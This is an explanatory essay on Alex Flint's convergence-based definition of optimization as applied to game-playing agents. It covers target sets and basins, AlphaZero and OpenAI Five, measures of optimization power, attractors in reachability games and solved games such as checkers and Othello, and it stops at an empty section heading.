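# Target sets of game-playing agents facing varied or adaptive opponents

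## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to converge on a target?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or the video game Dota 2. The strongest of these programs beat the best human players, and people often describe them as optimizing because, move after move, the game drifts towards a position in which the program has won. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that tries to define words like "agent" and "goal" exactly, have looked for a definition of optimization that would let them check this description. The research group Dovetail notes in its wiki page *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Alex Flint has proposed treating optimization as a kind of convergence, in which a system optimizes if it ends up in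 the same small set of states from many starting points, even when something interferes on the way.

### Flint's definition

In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that finds, at least approximately, the input that minimizes or maximizes a function. Engineers also speak of optimization when they improve a factory. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) asked what these two uses have in common and answered by describing a kind of physical system. An optimizing system, in his sense, tends to evolve towards a set of configurations (the target set) from any starting point in a larger set (the basin of attraction, or basin), and it keeps tending towards the same target set despite perturbations. A configuration is the complete arrangement of the system's parts at one moment. A perturbation is a change made from outside the system while it runs.

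His first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It stores an estimate *x* and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the function *f*(*x*) = (*x*² − 2)², which is zero exactly when *x*² = 2. The slope of this function at *x* is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). On each pass, the program multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from the estimate, stopping when the slope is almost zero. If the first guess is 1, the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004 and keeps rising slowly to 1.41421. If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimate falls slowly to the same answer. The change affects the path and the number of passes but not the result. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable that a running web server depends on, the server will probably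 crash or return something wrong.

The target set here has one member, the configuration in which the estimate equals the square root of two as closely as the machine can store it. Flint gives the basin as every number the variable can hold, but the basin of the code he prints is smaller. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root. A guess of exactly 0 stops the program at once, because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 30 overshoots to about −78 and then overshoots further on every pass. Flint's definition still holds, since it allows every basin to have a boundary. But the error shows how easy it is to overstate a basin, even for a program of a few lines, and chess positions are much harder to check than starting values of *x*.

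The same scheme covers physical processes. Flint imagines builders in a sealed chamber with materials, food, power and a blueprint. Left alone, this system tends towards a configuration that contains the house in the blueprint, and if someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day. A tree in a closed plot of ground tends towards its full size. It still does so after someone saws off a branch or even cuts the trunk at its base, though the cut changes which full-grown tree results. The tree's target set is large because its branches can divide in many ways. Games also have large target sets, because a player can win in many different final positions.

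Some systems do not converge on a target. Nudging one of the moving balls on a billiard table changes where they all come to rest. A satellite that is pushed stays in its new orbit. A capped bottle keeps its water in, but the starting set and the target set are the same, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

In every one of these cases Flint studies the whole closed system and does not look for an optimizer inside it. The house gets built by a system of builders and bricks together. For the tree, he thinks it makes no sense to ask which part does the optimizing and which part undergoes it, any more than one can ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He compares systems on three measures:

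- Robustness: along how many dimensions, and how strongly, one can disturb the system before it loses its tendency towards the target set.
- Duality: how far one can tell apart a component that does the optimizing and a component that it acts on. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic and a tree is not.
- Retargetability: whether a microscopic change, such as a few altered memory cells in the robot, produces a system that still optimizes but has a different target set.

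A reviewer who commented beneath the essay raised two objections that matter for games. The first is that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, because a system that is pushed but stays inside its basin will by definition still head for the target. Without those words, the definition describes an ordinary attractor in dynamical systems. This objection holds for a single push, but less clearly for repeated pushes, which can set a system back as fast as it advances, so that it stays inside its basin but never reaches the target. The second objection is that the definition leaves out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. For a program that knows the rules of its game, the main unknown is the other player.

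### Policies, self-play and two trained agents

Chess, Go and Dota 2 are zero-sum games, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the two scores always add up to zero. A terminal position is one where the rules end the game and assign the scores. A policy is a player's rule for picking moves. Under some policies, the player always picks the same move in the same position, while under others the player picks moves at random with certain probabilities.

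Once both players have a policy, the game runs without further outside input. Let *s* be a position with player A to move, let π_A and π_B be the players' policies, and let *R* be the rules, which turn a position and a move into the next position. A's move leads to *t* = *R*(*s*, π_A(*s*)), and B's reply leads to *s*′ = *R*(*t*, π_B(*t*)). This repeats from *s*′ until the game reaches a terminal position. Engineers call a system whose outputs feed back as its next inputs a closed loop. It is a closed system of the sort that Flint studies, with positions as its configurations. If the policies involve chance, the loop determines a probability for each possible ending. Replacing π_B gives a different closed loop, which may end in a different position even though the board, the rules and player A are unchanged.

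One of the two agents that will come up most often is DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost no knowledge beyond the rules. These are games of perfect information, meaning both players see the whole position. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a number *v* that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then plays out possible continuations from the current position, 800 of them per move during training. It favors moves that it has not yet tried often and that the network rates as probable or promising. The number of times it visits each move determines a second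 set of move probabilities, usually better than the network's own.

AlphaZero learns by self-play, that is, by playing against itself. The same network and the same search choose the moves for both sides. At the end of the game the rules score the terminal position as *z* = −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here **p** is the network's move probabilities, **π** is the search's move probabilities, and θ is the network's adjustable parameters. The first term penalizes a wrong estimate of the result, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. The adjusted network plays the next games. In chess, training took 44 million games and nine hours on thousands of specialized chips. The only reward is the final score, so AlphaZero gets no credit for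 capturing a queen.

OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, in which two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a character called a hero, and the game ends when one team destroys the central structure, called the ancient, in the other's base. A team sees only the area near its own units and buildings, so *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations, rather than the current position, to a probability distribution over actions. Five copies of one network, with about 159 million parameters, each control one hero. The copies receive nearly the same observations, plus an input that tells each copy which hero is its own. The network acts on every fourth frame, which comes to about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute match, while a chess game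 usually lasts about 80 moves. It uses no tree search, and hand-written scripts handle a few decisions, such as the order in which heroes buy items.

OpenAI Five also learned by self-play, with the latest version playing itself in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. Berner and colleagues varied the heroes and their items at random during training to prepare the agent for the range of situations that human opponents would create. They write that their goal was the highest possible probability of winning against professional human players. The training differed from that goal in two ways. The agent played current and older versions of itself instead of professionals, and it maximized a reward that counted things such as kills and collected resources as well as wins, minus what the other team earned by the same measure.

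Self-play makes it hard to identify an agent's target from its training games alone. When a program plays itself, every win for one copy is a loss for the other. Play between the copies tends toward finished games, but it doesn't favor wins for either copy unless the rules give an advantage to the side that moves first. To see the agent converge on its own wins, it has to play against a different opponent.

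### Kasparov and Mr. G

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than "Mr. G", a grandmaster of less than championship strength. Yudkowsky cannot predict Kasparov's next move. He can only guess at the best move with his own modest skill, and he would make the same guess for Mr. G. He concludes that his belief in Kasparov's strength is about how the game ends. He expects the final position to fall in the class of wins for Kasparov, rather than among the draws or the wins for Mr. G, and he counts resignation as a move that leads to a lost position. The more probability he places on the class of wins for Kasparov, the stronger he takes Kasparov to be.

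A definition by convergence suits games because an observer can know a good deal about the destination while knowing nothing about the path. Yudkowsky's other example adds something like a basin of starting points. A friend drives him to the airport in a city he does not know, and he cannot predict a single turn, yet he would be just as confident of arriving if the friend's house were in another part of town. Flint points out that Yudkowsky elsewhere measures optimization by how improbable the outcome would have been without the agent. Flint instead asks whether the system would still reach the outcome after a disturbance.

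Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* questioned how remarkable it is that we can predict Kasparov's win without predicting his moves. One observed that nobody can calculate the path of a pinball either, yet everyone knows it will end in the hole at the bottom, and gravity is not intelligent. Another replied that the odds at each bumper are enough to work out where the pinball ends, while the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict his result. That reply is not quite right, since complete odds for both players' moves in every position would determine the odds of the result. But nobody has those odds, and knowing that Kasparov wants to win is enough to predict the result without them. Flint's scheme handles the pinball more simply, by counting a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system and a ball with a robot that wants it at the bottom as a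 stronger one. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stays behind it, but the robot lifts the ball over. Kasparov is like the robot, because he finds another plan when his first one fails.

A third reader recognized the situation from control theory. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, one can predict the room's temperature months ahead without being able to predict when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat responds to changes in the weather. On this view, predicting that Kasparov will beat Mr. G is the same kind of prediction. The comparison fits Kasparov's side of the board but not his opponent's, because Mr. G looks for the moves that will hurt Kasparov most, while the weather does not change to counteract the heating.

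Mr. G also steers the game towards positions in which he wins. Against a club player, the audience could predict his victory without being able to predict his moves. When he plays Kasparov, the two players push the game towards sets of final positions that don't overlap, and the observer can predict the outcome only because he believes one player is stronger. If Kasparov played someone exactly as good as himself, the observer could no longer predict the winner, even though Kasparov would be choosing his moves with the same skill. Whether a player's games end in wins for him depends as much on the gap between him and his opponent as on his own abilities.

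Daniel Filan ran into the same difficulty in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, which examines rival definitions that count something as an optimizer if its goal would fare worse without it. He imagines playing Go well while, unknown to him, the master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he falters. His side would do better without him, so these definitions don't count him as an optimizer, though he is plainly playing to win. Filan thinks Flint's definition correctly counts him as optimizing to win, but adds in parentheses, "maybe only if I'm playing a weaker opponent".

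Flint's own examples don't need that qualification, because the people in them disturb the system and then leave it to recover. They move bricks at the building site, saw branches off the tree, or overwrite a number in the running program. None of them is an opponent who wants the site to stay empty, has the builders' skill, and gets a turn after each of theirs. A chess opponent also differs from the night visitor who takes down the walls, who perturbs the system from outside. The opponent supplies half of the moves, and the game cannot run without them, so by Flint's rule of studying the complete system, the opponent has to be part of it.

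## Do winning positions form a well-defined target set?

When the opponent is part of the system, the target set under Flint's definition must be a set of positions in which the two players' games tend to end. Players use "winning positions" to mean three different things, and only one of them can be the target set.

### Won, winning and rated as winning

The rules of a game determine which finished games belong to the set of wins, even in odd cases, as when a player resigns a game he could have saved. In chess, a player usually wins when the opponent is checkmated, resigns or runs out of time. A game that enters the set also stays there. Flint considered adding a time limit to his definition, so that a system would count as optimizing if it tends towards its target up to some time *T*, because every real system eventually runs down. Even the sealed chamber with the builders ends up full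 of uniform gas. A game has its own time limit. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, and the rules of chess impose a draw after 75 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move.

Players also call an unfinished position winning if one side can force a win whatever the other side does. Suppose that in tic-tac-toe X holds three corners, O holds the center and the fourth corner, and it is O's turn. X threatens to complete two lines and O can block only one, so X can force a win. The position is not in the target set, but X can reach the target set from it, so it is a candidate for the basin. It is only a candidate because X still has to choose the right square. After O blocks, three squares remain, and an X player who picks one at random has a one in three chance of completing the line on that turn. The set of forced wins depends only on the rules, so one can compute it without knowing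 anything about the actual players.

Finally, a player may call a position winning because they expect to win from it. AlphaZero's value *v* is such an expectation. It estimates the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, so a *v* of 0 can mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. AlphaZero also learns this estimate from games against itself, and another opponent may be harder or easier to beat. An estimate like this cannot define the target, because a faulty network that returned +1 for every position would then have reached its target before making a move.

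The target set for a player A therefore has to be the set of finished games that A has won. This definition also works for Dota 2, where neither team sees the whole position, because the rules still determine who has won.

### What two players converge on together

If A is clearly stronger than B, their games end in wins for A from many different openings, even if someone removes one of A's pawns along the way. "A has won" is then a target of the joint system in the same sense as the finished house is a target of the builders and their bricks. If a much stronger player replaces B, that set is no longer a target.

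*The ground of optimization* says that a satellite is not an optimizing system because it does not return to its old orbit after a push. A commenter shared notes from a colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, who pointed out that air resistance slowly brings a satellite down, so it does converge on being scorched junk on the ground. The thrusters that keep the satellite up are a disturbance if that is the target, but they are part of the optimizing system if the target is the original orbit, in which case air resistance is the disturbance. Similarly, each chess player's moves disturb the convergence on a win for the other, so which player counts as the disturbance depends on which target set the observer picks. The observer can learn only from the results of games whether the system actually tends towards that set.

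When a Go agent plays a copy of itself under the usual scoring, which rules out draws, the two copies reliably reach only the set of finished games. Two players who move at random also reach that set, because the rules bring every game to an end. Reaching it is therefore no evidence of skill.

In chess, two copies of a strong program mostly draw. Drawn games are a narrower set than finished games, but reaching a draw isn't evidence of skill either, because players who move at random seldom reach checkmate and so also draw most of their games. Neither copy prefers a draw, which AlphaZero's training scores at 0, halfway between a loss and a win. The colleague's notes describe a similar case in nature, where predators and prey evolve until their numbers are roughly stable, although no animal aims for that balance. Flint can accept this result because he never asks which part of a system does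 the optimizing.

### How small a target is a win?

Flint also requires the target set to be small compared with the basin. This is one reason he excludes the capped bottle, whose target is as large as its basin. He also excludes the universe as a whole, which tends towards disorder, because almost every possible arrangement of matter is already disordered. He writes that the universe would be at most an extremely weak optimizing system. The colleague at Johns Hopkins disagreed, and would call a system strong if it gets nearly everything in its basin into the target.

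The requirement matters for games because a game has only two or three possible results. A full-grown tree is an extremely unlikely arrangement of atoms, whereas a player who knows nothing about strategy can expect to win a fair share of games against an equally ignorant opponent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes measuring optimization in bits. One ranks the possible outcomes by preference, finds the probability *p* that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have occurred without optimization, and takes log₂(1/*p*). An outcome with a one-in-eight chance of being matched or beaten by luck is worth three bits, and each further bit halves the chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the measure with an explicit default distribution, the probabilities one would assign to the outcomes if the agent did not act or took some default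 action.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to work out exactly. If both players choose uniformly among the empty squares and keep going until the board is full, even after one of them has made a line, each of the 126 ways of placing five Xs and four Os is equally likely. Of these final boards, 16 have no line and are draws, 62 have a line only for X, 12 have a line only for O, and 36 have lines for both. When both have a line, the player who finished first wins, which is X with probability 13/40. X therefore wins with probability (62 + 36 × 13/40)/126, or 58.5%. O wins 28.8% of games and 12.7% are draws.

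A guaranteed win is thus worth log₂(1/0.585) = 0.77 bits to X and log₂(1/0.288) = 1.80 bits to O. A draw is worth 0.49 bits to X and 1.27 to O, because the calculation counts every outcome at least as good as a draw. These amounts are small, especially compared with what a random player scores. A random X averages 0.51 bits per game over wins, draws and losses, so an X who won every time would be only about a quarter of a bit ahead.

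The numbers depend on what one counts. Yudkowsky allows an observer to count outcomes when there are finitely many, and in tic-tac-toe one can count either the distinct final boards or the distinct sequences of moves that lead to them.

| Default for comparison | X wins | O wins | Draws | Bits for a win by X | Bits for a win by O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players move at random | 58.5% | 28.8% | 12.7% | 0.77 | 1.80 |
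| Each of the 958 final boards counts once | 65.3% | 33.0% | 1.7% | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| Each of the 255,168 complete games counts once | 51.4% | 30.5% | 18.1% | 0.96 | 1.71 |

All of these defaults assume an unskilled opponent. If O never makes a mistake, no X can win, so *p* is zero for a random X and a win would have infinite value. If the default player would win half its games, a certain win is worth exactly one bit. For a win to be worth 20 bits, the default player would have to win only about once in a million games.

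The choice of default is awkward in chess. If the default is that Kasparov does not move, he loses on time, and every win is infinitely improbable. Someone else therefore has to make his moves, and the measure compares Kasparov with that substitute. Yudkowsky was aware that people choose such substitutes without noticing. He observed that they tend to assume a base level of intelligence, so a solution they find obvious does not seem improbable to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He also noted that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their optimization once, while the machine has to search for good moves in every game.

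A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that a program could now play provably correct checkers, and argued that playing checkers therefore requires no optimization power, since the program is as predictable as water running downhill. Another replied that producing the solution may still have required optimization. The same dispute came up under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, where a reader complained that, on a measure based on surprise, someone who knew everything would find no optimizers. The reply was that the measure depends on how surprising the result would be without an optimizer, whatever the observer believes. That answers the complaint, but the observer must still decide what "no optimizer" means. A third reader thought this was the entire problem, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in the desert, and explaining why requires the default probabilities that the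 measure takes as given.

The number of bits in a win is a poor test of whether a player optimizes. It changes with the opponent, who is a large part of the environment in a game. It also has a ceiling, so two programs that never lose to Mr. G get the same number of bits for beating him, even if one of them would easily beat the other. A more useful reading of Flint's requirement is that the basin must contain positions from which some weaker player in A's place would not have won. A set covering half of all outcomes can still be a demanding target if A reaches it after losing a rook.

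### Draws and degrees of success

A target set only divides states into those that count as success and those that don't, which is a crude way to describe success at chess. The reviewer who called Flint's clause about perturbations redundant also thought that utility functions, which give each outcome a number, suit agents better than target sets. Chess scoring already gives each outcome a number, with 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and 0 for a loss.

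Two nested target sets can partly represent A's preferences among wins, draws and losses. The inner set contains A's wins, the outer set contains its wins and draws, and each has its own basin. A grandmaster with a slightly worse position may be outside the inner set's basin but well inside the outer set's. But these sets don't determine how much risk A should take. Suppose A can choose between a line that certainly draws and a line that wins half the time and loses half the time. The gamble is better if the target is wins, and the safe line is better if the target is wins and draws. On AlphaZero's scale of −1, 0 and +1, the two lines have equal expected value. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that an agent needs numbers, not just a ranking, to choose between actions with uncertain results. Against an opponent whose replies are unknown, nearly every move has an uncertain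 result.

Flint was reluctant to replace target sets with orderings over states. Another commenter had raised the case of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and so has no final state to reach. Flint agreed that his definition cannot handle this case, but he worried that every system would then count as an optimizing system, because an observer can always find some ordering that fits what the system does. A chess player who loses every game, for example, would count as a superb optimizer with a preference for losing. The commenter replied with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so only an ordering that ranks all states equally would fit. Flint accepted this and became more open to orderings, provided that one could also measure how tightly an ordering constrains the system. An ordering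 that ranks all states equally would have to score zero, and one that just ranks disordered states higher would have to score very low.

In a game, the rules rank the outcomes before anyone plays, which makes it easier for an observer to avoid choosing a ranking that fits the player's behavior. If the observer uses the ranking in the rules, a player who always loses is not optimizing for wins.

Multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding the same amount to each does not change their meaning, so scoring chess as 1, ½ and 0 should give the same result as scoring it as +1, 0 and −1. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to meet this condition by measuring every utility from the worst outcome and calculating what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. For X in random tic-tac-toe, wins account for 90% of the expected score,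 so a win is worth 0.15 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1000 that never happens raises the value of the same win to 0.77 bits. The post rejects this version because it depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of occurring, and it ends without a measure that it calls satisfactory.

Going back to sets does not remove all arbitrary choices either, since the size of a set depends on how one describes the system. A commenter on Flint's essay observed that one can add dummy variables to any system and have the dynamics reset them to zero at each step, which makes the basin as large as one likes while the target stays the same size. A chess program that cleared a 64-bit scratch register before each move would have a basin about 18 billion billion times larger without playing any better. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest description of the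 system, but admitted that observers with different starting assumptions might still disagree. The rows of the table above differ for a similar reason, since a final board and the record of a whole game are different configurations. The choice of description affects claims about how small the winning set is and how large the basin is next to it, but not which games A has won.

### Wins, margins and OpenAI Five's reward

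A program that keeps winning might be converging on wins themselves or on something that usually comes with them, such as a large margin. Go players compare the territory and stones each side holds at the end, so one can win by half a point or by fifty. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, received the same reward for either. When ahead, it often played moves that gave away points, which commentators called slack, and in May 2017 it won its first game against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point. Giving away points makes sense for a player that cares only about winning, if the safer move raises its chance of winning from, say, 95% to 99%, but not for one that wants the largest possible margin.

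The program's choices when margin and safety conflict show that it maximizes its chance of winning rather than its margin. The final result alone could not have shown this, because a program that maximized its margin would also have won most of its games. Another test would be to change the komi, the points that White receives for moving second. A program that maximizes its expected margin should play the same moves as before, while one that maximizes only its chance of winning should take more risks when the change puts it behind.

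KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu described in 2019, has a mixed objective. Wu kept +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and added a term for the score:

*u* = ±1 + 0.5 · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*)

Here *x* is the final margin, *x*₀ is the margin that the network expects at the start of the search, and *b* is the width of the board. Wu wanted a program more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with a handicap. The added term always lies between −0.5 and +0.5, so every win has a higher value than every loss, and the largest wins have the highest value. KataGo can still accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for more points. On a full-size board, finishing ten points above expectation adds about 0.15 to *u*, the same as raising the chance of winning by almost eight percentage points. KataGo and AlphaGo can therefore have the same target set but choose different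 moves in the same position, because they rank the positions inside the set differently.

In Dota 2 the gap between the reward and the result is wider. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five received 5 points for winning and 2.25, 3 or 4.5 points for each tower its team destroyed along the three main paths, with more for towers closer to the enemy base. The nine towers were worth 29.25 points in all, almost six times as much as the win. OpenAI Five also received smaller rewards for gold and experience. A kill brought in so much of both that the researchers gave the kill itself a negative reward to reduce the total. Every reward except the one for winning was multiplied by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, so after half an hour a 4.5-point tower was worth just under one point, while the win was still worth five.

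The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes two uses of the word "goal". Target states are what an agent's actions aim to bring about, and success metrics are the quantities that shape the agent as it learns. For a trained agent, the reward is the success metric, and the target states are whatever the learned policy pursues. The essay also notes that the reward that best teaches an agent to pursue certain states need not be the one that matches those states most closely. On this view, it makes sense to reward towers and gold, because a win comes only after tens of thousands of decisions and gives little guidance about any one of them.

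The reward alone is not enough to establish what OpenAI Five converges on. The policy is fixed once training stops, and the only way to find out where its games tend to end is to observe them. Wins are weak evidence that it converges on winning, because a team with more gold and fewer lost towers usually wins anyway. A match in which the team could either destroy the ancient immediately or safely collect gold for another ten minutes would be better evidence. The falling value of every reward except the win gave the policy an incentive during training to finish the game, but only its choice in such a match would show whether it had learned to.

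## From which positions can a win be forced, and do trained agents win from them?

Unlike A's basin, the set of positions from which A can force a win doesn't depend on how well A plays or who the opponent is. In games without chance or hidden information, one can in principle compute this set exactly. Mathematicians who study games on graphs call it an attractor. Researchers can use it to check how often a trained agent wins from positions where it could force a win.

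### Working backward from the target

A graph here is a set of points with arrows between them. Each point represents a position, including whose turn it is, and each arrow a legal move. A token marks the current position, and the player whose turn it is moves it along one of the arrows. *Games on Graphs* (Giannetti, 2024) defines a reachability game as one in which a player wins if the token ever reaches a given set of target positions. The other player wins if it never does.

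The following procedure finds every position from which A can force the token into the target set *F*:

1. Begin with a set that contains only the positions in *F*.
2. Add each position where A is to move and at least one move leads into the set.
3. Add each position where the opponent is to move and every move leads into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

If *S*ᵢ is the set after *i* rounds, with *S*₀ = *F*, each round computes

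*S*ᵢ₊₁ = *S*ᵢ ∪ {A's positions with some move into *S*ᵢ} ∪ {the opponent's positions with every move into *S*ᵢ}

Every round but the last adds at least one position, so the procedure must stop. A well-written program takes time proportional to the number of positions plus the number of moves.

A position's rank is the round in which it enters the set, and A wins by always moving to a position of lower rank. Step 2 guarantees that A has such a move, and step 3 admits a position only if all of the opponent's moves lead to lower ranks. The rank falls with every move, so the token reaches *F* within as many moves as the rank of the starting position. From a position outside the set, A has no move into it, and the opponent always has a move that stays out, since otherwise step 3 would have added the position. Neither player needs to remember earlier moves.

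A drawn final position has no moves out of it, so the condition "every move leads into the set" holds for it automatically, and step 3 would count it as a win for A. Adding an arrow from each finished position back to itself prevents this.

The result is a basin against every opponent, because step 3 accounts for every legal reply. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) defines an attractor as the vertices from which a player can reach the target against all strategies of the other player. Predicting that Kasparov will beat Mr. G requires a belief about the strength of both men, whereas predicting a win from inside the attractor requires knowing only that A will play the right moves. That is a strong assumption, because the attractor shows that a winning strategy exists, but a player who doesn't know the strategy can leave the attractor on the next move.

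### Twenty-one stones

A small game shows the whole procedure. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A's target is the position in which the pile is empty and the opponent is to move, which means that A has just taken the last stone. Working backward gives these layers:

| Layer | Player to move | Stones in the pile |
|---|---|---|
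| 0 | Opponent | 0 |
| 1 | A | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | Opponent | 4 |
| 3 | A | 5, 6 or 7 |
| 4 | Opponent | 8 |
| … | … | … |
| 10 | Opponent | 20 |
| 11 | A | 21, 22 or 23 |

With one, two or three stones left on A's turn, A takes them all. With four left on the opponent's turn, the opponent has to leave one, two or three, which are all in layer 1. From five, six or seven, A can leave four. The pattern repeats, so the player to move loses exactly when the number of stones is a multiple of four. Taking one to three stones from a multiple of four never leaves another multiple of four, but from any other number a player can leave a multiple of four by taking the remainder after division by four.

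Since 21 is one more than a multiple of four, player A can force a win when starting with 21 stones. A takes one stone, leaving 20, and then answers each of the opponent's moves by taking four minus the number the opponent took. Position 21 is in layer 11, so the win takes at most 11 moves, six by A and five by the opponent. The opponent cannot change this length, because each of their moves and A's reply together remove four stones. In chess, a layer number is usually only an upper limit, because a careless defender can lose sooner.

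The attractor contains 16 of the 21 piles that A might face on its turn, from one stone to 21. From any of those 16 with three or more stones, only one of the three moves keeps the forced win, so a player who picked at random would usually lose it immediately. From the other five piles, A cannot force a win but can still win if the opponent doesn't know the rule about multiples of four.

### Draws and Zermelo's theorem

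The stone game always has a winner, but chess can end in a draw. Running the procedure twice, once with A's wins as the target and once with B's, handles draws. From the positions that neither run collects, each player can avoid losing but neither can force a win. A player who only needs to avoid losing is playing what Giannetti calls a safety game, which the player wins by keeping the token within a set of safe positions forever. Every safety game is a reachability game for the other player. A can avoid losing exactly from the positions outside B's attractor, so those positions are A's basin for the larger target of wins and draws.

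The claim that every position belongs to one of these three regions is usually called Zermelo's theorem, after Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, report that he was more interested in how long a player needs to force a win. He claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. If a winning position came up twice, he argued, White could play the first time as he did the second time and win sooner. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig pointed out that this argument assumes Black will reply the same way both times, although Black is free to reply differently.

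Zermelo then sent Kőnig a better proof, which Larson (2008) reconstructs in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*. The proof groups the positions in which White is to move by *r*, the smallest number of moves in which White can force a win. If some position needs *r* moves, then another needs *r* − 1, because Black must have a reply to White's best first move that leads to such a position. Every number from 1 to the length of the longest win therefore has at least one position of its own, so the longest win cannot take more moves than there are positions. These groups are the layers of the stone game, with only White's moves counted.

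László Kalmár proved the division into three regions in 1928–29, for games that may have infinitely many positions. He described the winning positions as the smallest set that contains every position from which A can move into the set and every position from which all of B's moves lead into it. In a finite game, the procedure builds this same set.

None of these proofs shows which region contains the starting position of chess. Larson notes that Zermelo acknowledged this and added that if there were a method for finding out, chess would in some sense cease to be a game.

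### Games that researchers have solved

The procedure is simple, but most games have too many positions to run it on. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the start, but not a strategy for achieving it. A weak solution adds such a strategy. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise, so only it includes the complete attractor.

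Chess is strongly solved for endgames with few pieces. Computers have worked backward from checkmate and stored the result of every such position in databases called endgame tablebases. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post on the chess site Lichess, revoof announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the first free tablebase for seven pieces, including the two kings. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so some forced wins take too long to count. The tablebase marks these wins separately.

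Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and produced a program that never loses from the starting position. They worked backward from the end of the game to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. One forced win among the ten-piece positions takes 279 moves, counting both sides. They then searched forward from the start until the lines reached positions in this database. To show that a player can hold a draw, a program needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so it can ignore most of the game's 500 billion billion positions. The work began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak.

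The 39 trillion positions are only about one in 13 million of the positions in checkers, so neither player's full attractor is known yet. Schaeffer and colleagues write that their proof may not show how to win after an opponent's losing mistake. A program that follows the proof can guarantee the target of wins and draws from the start, but it may be unable to win from some positions where a win can be forced.

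Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims a weak solution for Othello, a board game with about 10²⁸ possible positions. He predicted the results of 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares, chosen so that the starting position must be a draw if every prediction is correct. To check the predictions, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares using a modified version of the Othello program Edax, which searched some 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. Takizawa says his result only just qualifies as a weak solution because his program still needs long calculations in some positions. He cannot rule out hardware errors, though he thinks they are very unlikely to change the result. If the proof is correct, his program never loses from the starting position, but he does not guarantee that it will take advantage of an opponent's blunder.

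Nobody has solved full chess. Takizawa speculates that it may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but thinks this might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, so the starting position probably lies in neither player's attractor. If they are right, no chess program can have the starting position in its basin against every opponent, and AlphaZero can win from there only if its opponent makes at least one mistake that turns a draw into a loss.

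A program that knows the exact result of every position can still try to induce such mistakes. Researchers have strongly solved the board game Nine Men's Morris, which is also a draw. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) sorts the game's drawn positions by how hard it should be for an opponent to avoid losing. In one class of these positions, the program's opponent almost always made a mistake and lost.

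A weak player can also lose from positions outside the opponent's attractor. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), several automatically produced players faced Kingsrow, a checkers engine with exact endgame databases. Players that used no search lost virtually every game. With a search guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb, they drew no games at 100 simulations per move and 1.1% at 1,600. A player that made no mistakes from the starting position would have drawn every game.

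### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

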